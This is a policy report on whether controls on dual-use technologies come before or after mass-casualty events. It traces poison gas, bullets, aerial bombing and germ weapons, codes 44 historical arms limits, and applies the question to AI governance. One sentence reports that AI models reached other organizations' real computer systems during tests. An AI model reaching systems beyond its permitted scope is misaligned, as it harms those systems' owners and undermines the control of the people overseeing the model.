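# The timing of controls on dual-use technologies: before or after mass-casualty events

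## Dual-use technologies, controls and the question of timing

Dual-use technologies have both peaceful and military uses, and governments have restricted some weapons based on them before their use in war and others only afterward. In October 1995, states meeting in Vienna banned the use of laser weapons designed to blind people, before any confirmed use of one in war. When the ban took effect in July 1998, the International Committee of the Red Cross's press release *Ban on blinding laser weapons now in force* (1998) called it the first since 1868 on a weapon not yet deployed on the battlefield. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, the need to stop the spread of nuclear weapons was evident from 1945, but the treaty itself dates from 1 July 1968, almost 23 years after the bombing of Hiroshima.

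A government can restrict a new technology with military or criminal uses when harm is only predicted, or wait until harm has occurred. When governments usually impose controls and when they should are separate questions, but people often answer one with evidence about the other.

### What makes a technology dual-use

A dual-use technology is a technology, material or body of knowledge with both peaceful uses and uses in weapons. European Union export law similarly defines dual-use items as goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses, according to EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*. Digital Watch's *Updated EU regulation on dual-use enters into force* adds that the definition covers anything that could help someone design, develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

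Chlorine is a simple chemical example. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with it, and armies have killed people with it. Banning the substance would be absurd, so the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that outlaws chemical weapons, turns on purpose. Chlorine becomes a chemical weapon, The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains, when someone releases it as a method of warfare, in an act of terrorism or in any other deliberate attempt to hurt people or animals. The same test covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. Even the chemicals on the treaty's control lists can have important scientific and economic uses, as the OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) notes. (The OPCW, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, carries out the treaty.)

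Research on the H5N1 influenza virus is dual-use. Almost no one is immune to the virus and roughly half of the known human cases have been fatal, but it does not yet spread efficiently between people, according to *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026). Scientists who study how it adapts to mammals can warn of a pandemic and help prepare vaccines, but their findings would also interest someone who wanted to start a pandemic. The dual-use item here is knowledge, which is much harder to secure than a drum of chemicals.

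Software can also be dual-use. A program that finds security flaws in other software can help that software's owner fix them or help an intruder exploit them. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) applied the term to the whole field of AI, on the grounds that AI systems and the knowledge of how to design them have both civilian and military uses and, more broadly, both beneficial and harmful ones.

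Peaceful and dangerous uses are much harder to separate for some technologies than for others. Brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons, and Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that early efforts to restrict those weapons even considered limits on breweries. AI is an extreme case. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compare it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and liken a pledge of "no AI" in war to a pledge of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. They still see room for control. States of that period tried to limit particular products of industry, such as poison gas and exploding bullets, and sometimes succeeded. Restricting particular applications of a general-purpose technology is usually more workable than restricting the technology itself.

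### The stages and forms of control

A control is any rule, binding or voluntary, that limits research on a technology or its production, possession, transfer or use. These stages are listed roughly in the order a weapon passes through them, and a rule can apply to just one.

At the research stage, Brundage and colleagues suggested that AI researchers assess the risks of especially sensitive work before they publish it. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers production and possession. It forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, but permits toxic chemicals for industry, farming, medicine, research and other peaceful purposes, according to the *CWC Global Chemical Industry Compliance Programme* (2006). The more modest START treaties let the United States and Russia keep long-range nuclear weapons but reduced the number, according to *Governing dual-use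 technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024).

Rules on transfer are one kind of access control, a category that covers any rule on who may obtain a material, tool, model or piece of knowledge. Other examples include export licences and the checks that suppliers of synthetic DNA run on customers before shipping orders. A use ban comes last in the sequence. It forbids armies to use a weapon but does not necessarily forbid anyone to make or hold it. The blinding laser agreement bans both use and transfer, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) pointed out that it leaves production legal.

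Whether a control comes in time depends on the stage it targets. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, records that a Chinese and an American laser capable of blinding people were close to manufacture in 1995. A ban on development would already have been late by then, but a ban on use could still come before the harm.

A single danger can also offer several places to intervene. On biological threats, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) deals separately with general-purpose AI models, biological data, AI tools built for biology, and the laboratories and DNA suppliers that turn a design into a physical thing. Policymakers who fail to restrict general-purpose models can still restrict the laboratories and suppliers.

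Controls also take different legal forms. Treaties bind the states that join them, but some provide much stronger powers than others. The OPCW can send inspectors into member states, but the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no formal inspection process. Wasil and colleagues note that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme while a party to that convention, until defectors exposed the work. Statutes bind people and companies within a country, and the European Union's export regulation binds those within the EU. An export licence is the individual permission such a law requires before a sale abroad.

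Other controls have no legal force. A professional norm is a shared expectation among scientists or engineers about what they will not do or publish. Company policies have become important for AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says it tests every model for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and computer security and publishes its risk reports. A company can adopt or drop such a policy quickly, without waiting for a legislature.

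Scharre and Lamberth found little support in the history of arms control for the idea that binding rules work better than voluntary ones. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, but they have complied with the Australia Group, an informal arrangement that limits exports useful for chemical and biological weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union also held back from some weapons without any written agreement. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the difference in compliance to whether each side fears that the other will respond in kind and whether each can see what the other is doing.

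### Wars, attacks and accidents

A mass-casualty event is a single attack or accident that kills or injures dozens of people or more. This threshold is conventional but not arbitrary. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) expects an AI catastrophe to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and reports that this fits both the top tier of China's disaster relief plan and the meaning of "catastrophic risk" in Senate Bill 53, a California law on AI. The definition used here excludes purely financial harm, such as a cyberattack that costs billions of dollars but injures nobody.

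Events of the same size can call for different rules, depending on who caused them. When a state uses a weapon in war, the usual remedy is an agreement among states, because the parties who might use the weapon are the ones negotiating and each has something to fear from the others. Scharre and Lamberth state that in the heat of war, armies are restrained by fear of enemy reprisal rather than by the disapproval of other countries.

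Treaties and deterrence don't work well against a sect or a lone attacker, who signs no treaties and may have no cities to retaliate against. The practical course is to keep the means of attack out of their hands through licences, customer checks, secure storage and criminal law. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarizes a policy analysis which argues that restricting access to information and materials may stop a lone attacker from using biological weapons, but mostly cannot stop a state programme, which other states have to deter.

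Accidents differ again, because nobody meant harm and a ban on hostile use would not have prevented them. They lead to safety standards, inspections, liability for manufacturers and a duty to report failures. UN Secretary-General António Guterres drew on this tradition in November 2026 when he told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because governments held the makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A day earlier, he had asked countries to be more open about serious AI incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

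The categories can blur. Stanciuc mentions four cases, disclosed by Anthropic in 2026, in which its models reached other organizations' real computer systems during tests. If a person had done this on purpose, it would have been an attack. Still, the distinction matters for any argument from history, because a treaty that followed a war is weak evidence about whether shops will screen their customers after a bombing, and neither is much evidence of how regulators respond to a laboratory leak.

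### Two intuitions about timing

Many people believe that rules follow disasters because only disasters persuade. A restriction has drawbacks that its opponents can point to today, while the harm it would prevent is hypothetical. Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the ICRC, reports that when Sweden and Switzerland first proposed declaring laser attacks on people illegal in 1986, most governments took the weapons for science fiction. Years later, many were still indifferent to a problem that nobody had shown to be urgent.

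Lewis includes the same idea in his conditions for an agreement on AI. The parties must first share a perception of the threat, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. That crisis ended without a nuclear explosion, so his example suggests that governments need a common fear, but not necessarily a disaster to produce it.

Disasters can also teach governments about the technologies they want to control. Scharre and Lamberth write that states did not fully grasp the horror of poison gas or nuclear weapons until someone used them, and that rules drafted in advance can rest on wrong guesses about how a technology will develop. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) similarly notes that where past weapons treaties followed use, governments could learn from it. Acting without that knowledge is risky too. *Dark Speculation* (2025) considers what happens when a regulator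 or insurer greatly overestimates the probability or severity of a catastrophe and so needlessly prohibits or delays a useful technology.

Others argue that controls must come before a disaster because afterwards is too late. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) quotes the ICRC's president, Cornelio Sommaruga, who said of blinding lasers during the 1995 negotiations, "They should be banned before the disaster begins." By the time a disaster persuades states to act, its victims are already dead or maimed. An early ban is also easier politically, because armies do not yet depend on the weapon and few officials have a career tied to it. Scharre and Lamberth count this as the main advantage of an early ban, though they add that states may also hesitate to give up a weapon whose value they do not yet know. Some harms might also leave no second chance, and the standard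 example is a pandemic from an engineered virus.

A supporter of early rules can also doubt that a disaster would persuade anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines the common prediction that a limited AI disaster would be a "Chernobyl moment" that leads rivals to cooperate. It models two developers, each of whom compares the payoff from leading the race with the payoff from following. A catastrophe would hurt leader and follower alike, so the harm appears on both sides and cancels out. After a limited disaster, both developers may be more frightened but still race just as fast. If each believes it is the safer developer, fear could even make them speed up. In the model, a disaster helps only if it leads governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable for damage. The result depends on a stylized race in which the winner takes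 nearly everything, and it is weaker where second place is still valuable.

The two convictions are more compatible than they seem. The first is about what prompts governments to act, and the second is about the harm delay causes. Both could be true, in which case governments will tend to act at the wrong time. Their holders disagree about what to do in the meantime. Someone who holds the first has reason to draft rules and keep them ready for when governments start paying attention, while someone who holds the second will put the same effort into getting rules adopted now.

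Panjabi's proposal falls between the two. Officials would agree in advance on an observable warning sign and the action it will trigger. He used such a sign in 2023, when H5N1 infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. His team had already agreed that the warning sign would be sustained spread between people. They found no evidence of it, and he advised against alerting the president.

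### Why the question now matters for AI

Governments disagree about whether to control AI before or after a mass-casualty event. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the Council for international safeguards in September 2026. Britain and France agreed that rules should come now, while the United States rejected any new structure of global governance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested starting with a narrow measure such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. A few weeks earlier, Lewis had dismissed calls for such an agreement as disconnected from reality. *The Tragedy of Productivity* conjectures that the time between credible evidence of a dangerous AI ability and its deployment will be shorter than the time states took to negotiate past weapons treaties, but concedes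 that this is a guess about the future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that security rules respond to a model's demonstrated abilities before anyone sells it, because being caught unprepared is far worse than preparing too soon. Guterres told the Council in November that AI-enabled targeting had reached the battlefield, so controls on that use can no longer precede its deployment. There may still be time to act before AI enables someone to make a biological weapon. Panjabi wrote in October that a would-be maker still needs synthesized DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and that AI had not yet removed those barriers.

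## How to decide whether a control came before or after

Whether a control came before or after the harm can depend on which dates are compared, and there is often more than one possible date for each. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, dates from January 1993. That was 78 years after the first large gas attack, at Ypres in Belgium, and about ten years after Iraq began using gas against Iranian troops, but two years before a sect released sarin in the Tokyo subway.

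The choice of control matters just as much. Poison gas is a good example because states made several agreements about it over almost a century and writers often cite it as proof that rules follow disasters.

### Poison gas from 1899 to 1993

On 29 July 1899, at a peace conference in The Hague, governments agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The wording, preserved in the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, is narrow. It covers only projectiles, not other means of releasing gas, and it arguably excludes shells that also spread splinters, since gas was not their sole object. The ban applied only to wars between parties to the declaration and lapsed once a non-party joined either side. The United States refused to sign, so under these terms the declaration would have lapsed by April 1917, when the Americans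 entered the First World War.

Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, writes that the states that ratified the 1899 ban on such shells had not widely fielded them, and that the United States did not join because it was unsure of their effects and military value. According to The Trench, the American naval delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, argued that future weapons might be decisive without causing needless suffering.

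Controls on poison gas may have begun even before 1899. A note in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899* describes the declaration as expressing older customary rules against poison. Governments had also rejected gas on their own, as when the British cabinet turned down a plan to use asphyxiating smoke at the siege of Sebastopol in the 1850s and Napoleon III stopped French trials of asphyxiating shells in 1865.

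The date of first use is also unclear. Scharre and Lamberth describe four candidates within nine months. French troops threw tear gas grenades in August 1914, but the gas dispersed in the open air. In October, Germany fired 3,000 shells of a chemical irritant at British troops at Neuve-Chapelle, with no effect. On 31 January 1915, it fired 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian positions at Bolimów, but the chemical liquefied in the cold. On 22 April 1915, German soldiers at Ypres opened 5,730 canisters by hand and released 170 tons of chlorine, which killed or injured about 6,000 French troops.

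Six days later the British war minister, Lord Kitchener, reminded the House of Lords that Germany had signed the Hague declaration, according to *Asphyxiating Gases* in Papers Past. Germany answered that the declaration covered only projectiles. Scharre and Lamberth agree that this was technically correct, but note that Germany had already fired gas shells twice. Both sides soon fired them routinely. By the end of the war they had fired 66 million, and gas had killed an estimated 90,000 people.

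In 1922 the five main victors signed a treaty against gas, but France never ratified it and it did not take effect. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which did take effect, forbids the use in war of poisonous gases and, for the first time, of "bacteriological methods of warfare" (germ weapons). Its drafters asked states to accept the prohibition "so far as they are not already Parties to Treaties prohibiting such use". The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) interprets this clause as an invitation to join an existing ban. The protocol left states free to make and store gas. Many of them also declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy used it first, so in practice they had promised only not to use it first themselves.

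Watts counts six twentieth-century conflicts in which chemical weapons were used. The most notable after the First World War was the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s. Exporting countries formed the Australia Group in 1985, during that war. States met in Paris in 1989 with the same war in mind, and the Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993. Unlike the Geneva Protocol, the convention required states to destroy their stocks and banned retaliation with chemical weapons.

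### Two coding rules

Here, a control counts as early if governments adopt it before a technology's first *significant* harmful use. People can reasonably disagree about what is significant, so it helps to use two rules, one strict and one generous.

Under the any-use rule, a control is early only if states adopted it before anyone used the restricted weapon in war, even if the weapon worked badly. Under the widespread-use rule, a control is early if states adopted it before more than one army used the weapon regularly and before any single attack with it killed or injured thousands of people. The French grenades of August 1914 count under the any-use rule, but the first gas attack that counts under the widespread-use rule is Ypres, in April 1915. A ban on gas signed at Christmas 1914 would therefore have been early under the widespread-use rule but late under the any-use rule.

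Three further conventions apply to both rules. A control is dated from when it was agreed, not when it took legal effect. "Use" means use in war, so tests, accidents and stockpiles do not count. A control counts as restricting only what the agreement covers. This last convention matters most, because a single treaty can be late for one weapon and early for another. The Geneva Protocol was agreed ten years after chlorine was used at Ypres, but before German chemists developed nerve agents.

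| Control | What it restricts | Before any use? | Before widespread use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague declaration, 1899 | Use of gas projectiles | Yes | Yes |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Use of gas | No | No |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Use of germ weapons | No | Yes |
| Australia Group, 1985 | Exports useful for chemical and biological weapons | No | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Making, holding and using chemical weapons | No | No |

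The Geneva Protocol has two rows because gas and germs had different histories. Watts records that ancient armies drove diseased animals into enemy lines, so the ban on germ weapons doesn't count as "before" under the any-use rule. It did come before Japan's biological attacks on China, which caused as many as 500,000 casualties by one estimate he cites.

The table can be used to check a common claim. *The Tragedy of Productivity* compares gas with nuclear weapons and concludes that in both cases "the treaties followed the use of the weapons". For gas, it cites the 1915 attack, the 1925 protocol and the 1993 convention. Those dates are right, but it omits the 1899 declaration, which came 15 years before anyone used gas in the First World War. The same mistake is common in popular history. The headline of Roos (2021), *How the Shocking Use of Gas in World War I Led Nations*, credits the war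 with the ban, although the first sentence describes the 1899 pact. The ICRC's *Is arms control over emerging technologies just a peacetime luxury?* is more careful, saying that states *strengthened* the prohibition in 1925.

A narrower version of the claim holds, because states wrote their comprehensive gas treaties after mass use. But governments had already acted in 1899, with a weak ban that failed. Watts mentions a more favorable reading, in which the ban helped to restrain both sides for a considerable part of the war. This restraint cannot have amounted to much, since French troops used tear gas in the first month and Germany fired gas shells in the third.

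### Forty-four limits on weapons

To cover more than gas, this report uses Scharre and Lamberth's Appendix B, which lists 44 historical attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Hindu law to the 2008 convention on cluster munitions (bombs that scatter smaller bombs). For each attempt, they give the year, the legal form, the motive and their view of whether it succeeded. They do not say whether the attempt came before or after the weapon was used, so the coding below is this report's own.

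| When the limit came | Number | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Before any use | 13 | Gas projectiles (1899); air attacks on undefended towns (1907); weapons in Antarctica; weapons of mass destruction in space; weapons on the Moon; nuclear-free zones; nuclear weapons on the seabed; missile defences (1972); anti-satellite weapons; neutron bombs; fragments invisible to X-rays (1980); intermediate-range missiles (1987); blinding lasers (1995) |
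| After some use, before widespread use | 7 | Crossbows (1097, 1139); poisoned bullets (1675); explosive bullets (1868); expanding bullets (1899); poison (1899); projectiles dropped from balloons (1899); environmental warfare (1976) |
| After widespread use | 19 | Firearms in England (1523) and in Japan (1607); sawback bayonets; gas and germ weapons (1925); submarine attacks on merchant ships; size of navies (1922); nuclear tests; spread of nuclear weapons; biological weapons (1972); land mines (1980); incendiary weapons (1980); Australia Group (1985); missile exports (1987); size of nuclear arsenals; conventional forces in Europe; chemical weapons (1993); conventional arms exports (1996); land mines (1997); cluster munitions (2008) |
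| Not coded | 5 | Poisoned or barbed arrows; concealed weapons; fire-tipped weapons; weapons that cause superfluous injury; attempted bans on submarines |

Of the 39 coded limits, 13 (33 percent) came before any use and 20 (51 percent) came before widespread use. The claim that most limits on weapons came late is therefore true if "late" means after any use, but not if it means after widespread use, because the limits are almost evenly split under that rule.

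These numbers rest on many judgement calls, the simplest of which was to leave five entries uncoded. Nobody can date the three ancient Hindu prohibitions precisely enough for a comparison, "superfluous injury" is a category with no first use, and states never adopted the proposed bans on submarines.

Where an entry combines several agreements, the earliest one sets the date. The entry on submarine attacks on merchant ships is an exception. It is dated 1930 because the 1907 rules it begins with did not mention submarines. The 1925 entry covers both gas and germs and is coded according to gas. Limits on the size of navies or armies are coded according to the first wartime use of the ships, tanks and aircraft involved. Unwritten restraint counts as a control, as it does for Scharre and Lamberth, which affects anti-satellite weapons, neutron bombs and sawback bayonets. Soldiers already carried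 the bayonets when the norm against them arose.

The coding of several of the 13 earliest limits depends on a close reading. Besiegers used toxic fumes in antiquity, but not the gas projectiles that the 1899 declaration covers. The 1907 rule on undefended towns forbids bombardment by any means. It would be late if coded by artillery, but is coded here as a limit on air attack, following Scharre and Lamberth. Watts says only that no one is known to have widely deployed X-ray-proof fragments, which does not rule out an isolated use. The limit on blinding lasers is coded on the assumption that unconfirmed reports of their use are wrong. Apparently no one had fired a ground-launched missile with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres in war before the 1987 treaty banned that class. Shorter-range missiles had hit cities since 1944, so the limits on missile exports are coded as late.

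The middle group is the most open to dispute:

- **Explosive bullets.** Watts writes that their use against people reportedly prompted the 1868 ban. The ICRC has described that ban as covering a weapon not yet on the battlefield, which would raise the number of limits before any use to 14.
- **Expanding bullets.** British troops had used them in colonial wars, but they were not yet standard among European armies.
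- **Balloons.** Austria sent unmanned balloons carrying bombs against Venice in 1849.
- **Environmental warfare.** The United States seeded clouds to produce rain during the Vietnam War.
- **Crossbows.** Watts places their widespread adoption in Europe after most of the attempts to ban them. Chinese armies had used them for centuries, so on a worldwide view the popes were very late.
- **Poison and poisoned bullets.** Armies used poison now and then for more than two thousand years, and it never became a regular weapon.

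Nuclear weapons need two more decisions. First, the agreements on nuclear tests restrict testing itself, so tests count as use, and hundreds had taken place by the first of these treaties, in 1963. Second, Hiroshima and Nagasaki count as widespread use because, although there were only two attacks, they easily pass the threshold of thousands of casualties. If widespread use had to be frequent, the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons and on the size of arsenals would move into the middle group, and 22 of the 39 entries would then be early under the widespread-use rule. The entry on arsenals could even move to the top group if it were coded by long-range missiles, which no one has fired in war, instead of by the bomb.

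The date of agreement also doesn't show whether a control lasted. States banned dropping projectiles from balloons for only five years, according to the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*. The ICRC notes that France and Germany refused to renew the ban in 1907. The coding still counts it as a limit that preceded widespread use, although neither country was bound by it in 1914.

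### Biases in the record

An early control that works leaves no disaster to record, so a history that starts from disasters will miss it. Suppose there are ten dangerous weapons. Governments ban five in advance, and the bans hold. Armies use the other five, and governments then ban those too. A historian who starts from the attacks will find only the five late bans and may conclude that governments never act in time, when they did so in half the cases. A list of treaties is less likely to produce this error than a list of disasters, but people remember the gas attack at Ypres much better than the treaty that banned nuclear weapons from the seabed.

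The opposite error is to assume that an early control worked because the harm it was meant to prevent never happened. Scharre and Lamberth rate 11 of the 13 earliest limits as successful, at least for a time. No state has put weapons on the Moon, but it is hard to show that any state would have done so without a treaty. The two failures, on gas projectiles and on air attacks against undefended towns, were both tested by a world war between the great powers that had agreed to them, and most of the other limits have never faced such a test.

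Scharre and Lamberth's appendix also leaves out most failed proposals. Its only entry for a limit that states never adopted covers the attempts to ban submarines. Russia proposed a ban in 1899, when most delegates thought submarines would be useful only for defending coasts, and the conference voted it down. Elsewhere, the paper describes rules on air warfare drafted in 1923 that no state formally adopted. Watts adds unsuccessful efforts against fuel-air explosives and against flechettes, which are small metal darts fired in large numbers. A count of adopted agreements can therefore show what share of successful controls came early, but not the success rate of early proposals.

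Overlooking failed proposals can also make governments look less far-sighted than they were. The limit on incendiary weapons dates from 1980, decades after the firebombing of cities in the Second World War. But Britain saw the danger before the war and proposed a ban on their use, production and storage at the disarmament conference of 1932–34, though it failed to get agreement.

The 39 limits are also not independent of each other. Scharre and Lamberth observe that new agreements often build on earlier successful ones. Gas accounts for four entries in their list, one early and three late. If these were merged into one case dated from the first agreement, gas would count once, as early. The four regional treaties that created nuclear-free zones share one entry, and splitting them up would add three early cases. Ten of the 13 limits that came before any use belong to the Cold War, and the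 United States and the Soviet Union were the main parties to most of them. These ten are closer to one long negotiation between two rivals than to ten separate tests of whether governments can act in advance.

Nuclear weapons pose the largest difficulty. Every nuclear treaty is late if judged by the bomb, which destroyed two cities in 1945, but the treaties on space and the seabed are early if judged by those places. Seven of the 13 limits that came before any use count as early only because they are coded by something narrower than the underlying weapon. Five kept weapons out of a place (Antarctica, space, the Moon, the seabed and the nuclear-free zones), one concerned a variant of the nuclear bomb and one a range of missile. If all seven were coded by the underlying weapon, the number of limits that came before any use would fall from 13 to 6 of 39 (15 percent), and the number before widespread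 use from 20 to 13 (33 percent). The same dates can therefore be used to argue that governments nearly always act too late (6 of 39) or that they act in time about half the time (20 of 39).

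## Weapons limited before they were used

Governments have sometimes given up a weapon before seeing what it could do, but sceptics argue that they gave up only weapons they did not want. Secure World Foundation's *Evolution of treaties from conception to birth* similarly lists "weapons of relative military obsolescence" among the areas where arms control treaties have succeeded. If the sceptics are right, we can learn little from the early limits about whether governments can restrain a weapon that armies value. Their explanation fits some cases very well and others only in part.

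### Explosive and expanding bullets

In 1863 Russian designers produced a rifle bullet that exploded on contact with a hard surface, to blow up ammunition wagons. An 1867 version also exploded on contact with soft targets, including people and horses. According to lagen.nu's *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, the Russian government was unwilling to use the new bullet or let another country benefit from it, so it proposed an international ban. Carnahan adds in *Weapons* that Russia had several potentially hostile neighbours and would not give up a new weapon unless they did too.

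By then Prussia, Austria, Switzerland and Bavaria had developed exploding bullets of their own. Carnahan traces the first use to the American Civil War, after which the U.S. Army's Ordnance Department decided that the bullets were inhumane and that it should never buy them again. The ban therefore came after some use but before any European army had made the bullet standard. It fits a separate category that Neil Renic, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, has for rules made while a weapon is in use but still new and uncommon (described in a University of Oxford seminar notice).

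Russia hoped to settle the question of exploding bullets by letter and sent out its first proposal in May 1868. Prussia then asked to widen the talks to other weapons, perhaps to make them fail, and Russia had to call a conference. Britain at first refused to attend. Its army was smaller than those of the other great powers, and it relied on industry and invention to make up the difference, so a general limit on military technology would have hurt it more than its rivals. It eventually agreed to discuss only exploding bullets.

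The delegates banned explosive and incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grams, a limit chosen to cover bullets but not the artillery shells that every army meant to keep. In the preamble, reproduced in the ICRC's *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles*, they claimed to have settled where "the necessities of war" should give way to humanity. But the operative clause, quoted by Finabel (2026), an organisation of European land forces, covers only wars the signatories fought "among themselves". Britain had insisted on a restriction of this kind, which left the signatories free to fire exploding bullets at people in Asia and Africa whose rulers had not signed the declaration.

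The sceptics' explanation fits this case fairly well. Carnahan writes that an ordinary rifle bullet usually put a soldier out of action, so an exploding one mostly made a disabling wound worse. But the inventor of the British version expected every army to adopt it, and Russia wanted to keep it for use against ammunition wagons until the delegates settled on a complete ban.

In the First World War, British warplanes fired incendiary bullets from their machine guns. Germany threatened to try captured airmen as war criminals under the 1868 declaration, but then backed down. Carnahan reports that legal experts today generally accept small explosive and incendiary bullets in air warfare, though still not in infantry rifles, so the ban has lasted only where the bullets offered little advantage.

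Expanding bullets resulted from a later change in rifles. *Bullets That Do Not Kill* (Abbenhuis, 2026) connects the controversy to the smokeless-powder ammunition of the 1890s, whose metal-jacketed bullets made smaller, cleaner wounds than the large bullets of the previous generation. Some people called the new bullets "humanitarian", but the British army complained that they did not stop a charging man. It began making bullets with exposed tips that spread open on impact at a factory in Dum Dum, near Calcutta. The soft lead bullets of earlier decades had also tended to expand in the body, as Finabel notes.

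British troops had already fired these "dum-dum" bullets on India's north-west frontier and in Sudan when Swiss and Dutch delegates raised the subject at The Hague in 1899. Campaigners against the bullets could therefore cite real victims. In *Humanitarian bullets and man-killers*, Abbenhuis, Bogdan and Wordsworth attribute the ban largely to a media spectacle about the wounds. A German professor, Paul von Bruns, had also fired expanding bullets into animal carcasses and published the results.

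Campaigners also had a legal precedent in the St Petersburg declaration. In 1898, critics in the British Parliament asked whether the new bullet broke it. The government could answer that the bullet did not explode, but found it harder to deny that the bullet violated the declaration's spirit. At The Hague, the British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, argued that "savages" kept charging after two or three ordinary bullets had gone through them. Only Britain and the United States voted against the ban, and Britain accepted it in 1907.

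The sceptics are only half right here, because Britain valued expanding bullets and gave them up anyway. The other governments gave up little, since few of their armies used the bullets, and some were pleased to take an advantage away from Britain. *Against the laws of humanity* finds that military interests and ethical concerns influenced both the calls for a ban and the reaction against them. British diplomatic correspondence suggests that the talk of colonial wars was partly a cover for Britain's wish to keep the bullets for use in Europe. Britain's attachment to the bullets did not prevent a ban in a case where its rivals had little use for them and Britain cared about its reputation.

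### From balloons to bombers

Russia also proposed in 1899 that armies should not drop explosives from balloons. Balloons drifted with the wind, and nobody could aim accurately from one. The conference agreed to a ban but limited it to five years, because delegates expected steerable airships would soon make bombing more precise and so perhaps more acceptable. Austria-Hungary, France, Germany, Italy and Russia ratified it. Britain did not, and Lord Wolseley, the head of its army, wanted to experiment with dropping bombs.

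By the second Hague conference, in 1907, the two sides had switched positions. France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aeronautics and opposed renewing the ban. Britain now worried that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy, and supported renewal. Too few major powers accepted the renewed ban for it to matter. But the conference extended the existing rule against bombarding undefended towns to cover attacks from the air, by adding the words "by whatever means".

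In November 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire, an Italian pilot carried out the first successful bombing from an aeroplane. By the end of the First World War, all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities. In 1923 a commission of jurists drafted rules that would have outlawed bombing meant to terrorize civilians, but no government adopted them. At the disarmament conference of 1932–34, the United States proposed abolishing all bombers. Some delegates objected that a ban would achieve little while airlines existed, because civil aircraft could replace the bombers.

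German and Italian aircraft bombed the Basque town of Guernica in 1937, and the mass bombing of cities followed in the Second World War. States did not formally agree on a set of rules for air attacks on targets on land until 1977, 78 years after the balloon ban.

Bombing fits the sceptics' explanation better than any other case, because governments banned it when they could not do it well and lost interest in the ban as soon as they could. But a weapon's military value can also give a state a selfish reason to support limits on it. Britain supported restrictions in 1907, and again in the 1930s, because it expected bombing to be effective and feared that other states would gain more from it.

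### Germ weapons in 1925 and 1972

In 1925, delegates at a Geneva conference on the arms trade took up a ban on poison gas, and Poland suggested extending it to "bacteriological methods of warfare." No army had a germ weapon ready for the battlefield, although German agents had infected horses and mules intended for Allied armies during the First World War. The delegates agreed to the addition with little resistance because their countries had so little to give up.

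The clause then failed where it mattered most, in Japan. Japan signed the protocol but did not ratify it until 1970, and in the 1930s its army began the programme that led to the attacks on China. According to an often repeated story, Shiro Ishii, the army doctor who ran the programme, reasoned that a weapon terrible enough for diplomats to ban must be worth having. If the story is true, the early ban drew the attention of the only person who went on to use the weapon on a large scale.

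The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the hardest case to classify. It is late under the coding rules above, because Japan had already killed many people with germ weapons. But no large-scale use had followed in the 27 years since Japan's defeat, and the arsenals the convention was meant to eliminate were mostly newer. By the 1960s the United States had bombs and spray tanks designed to spread germs over wide areas. Nobody had used those in war, so someone who dates the convention by the weapons of its own time could call it early.

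In 1968 Britain proposed negotiating on germ weapons separately from gas, which armies were much less willing to give up. The Soviet Union and its allies objected at first, and so did some non-aligned countries, which feared that a separate treaty would remove the pressure for a ban on chemical weapons. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up germ weapons whether or not anyone else did. The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in 1971, and governments signed it in April 1972.

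Unlike the 1925 clause, the convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Such weak oversight is common in arms control. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) analysed 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 percent of the weapons they regulate are under no oversight.

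The United States destroyed its stocks, while the Soviet Union expanded its secret programme soon after signing and hid part of it within a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

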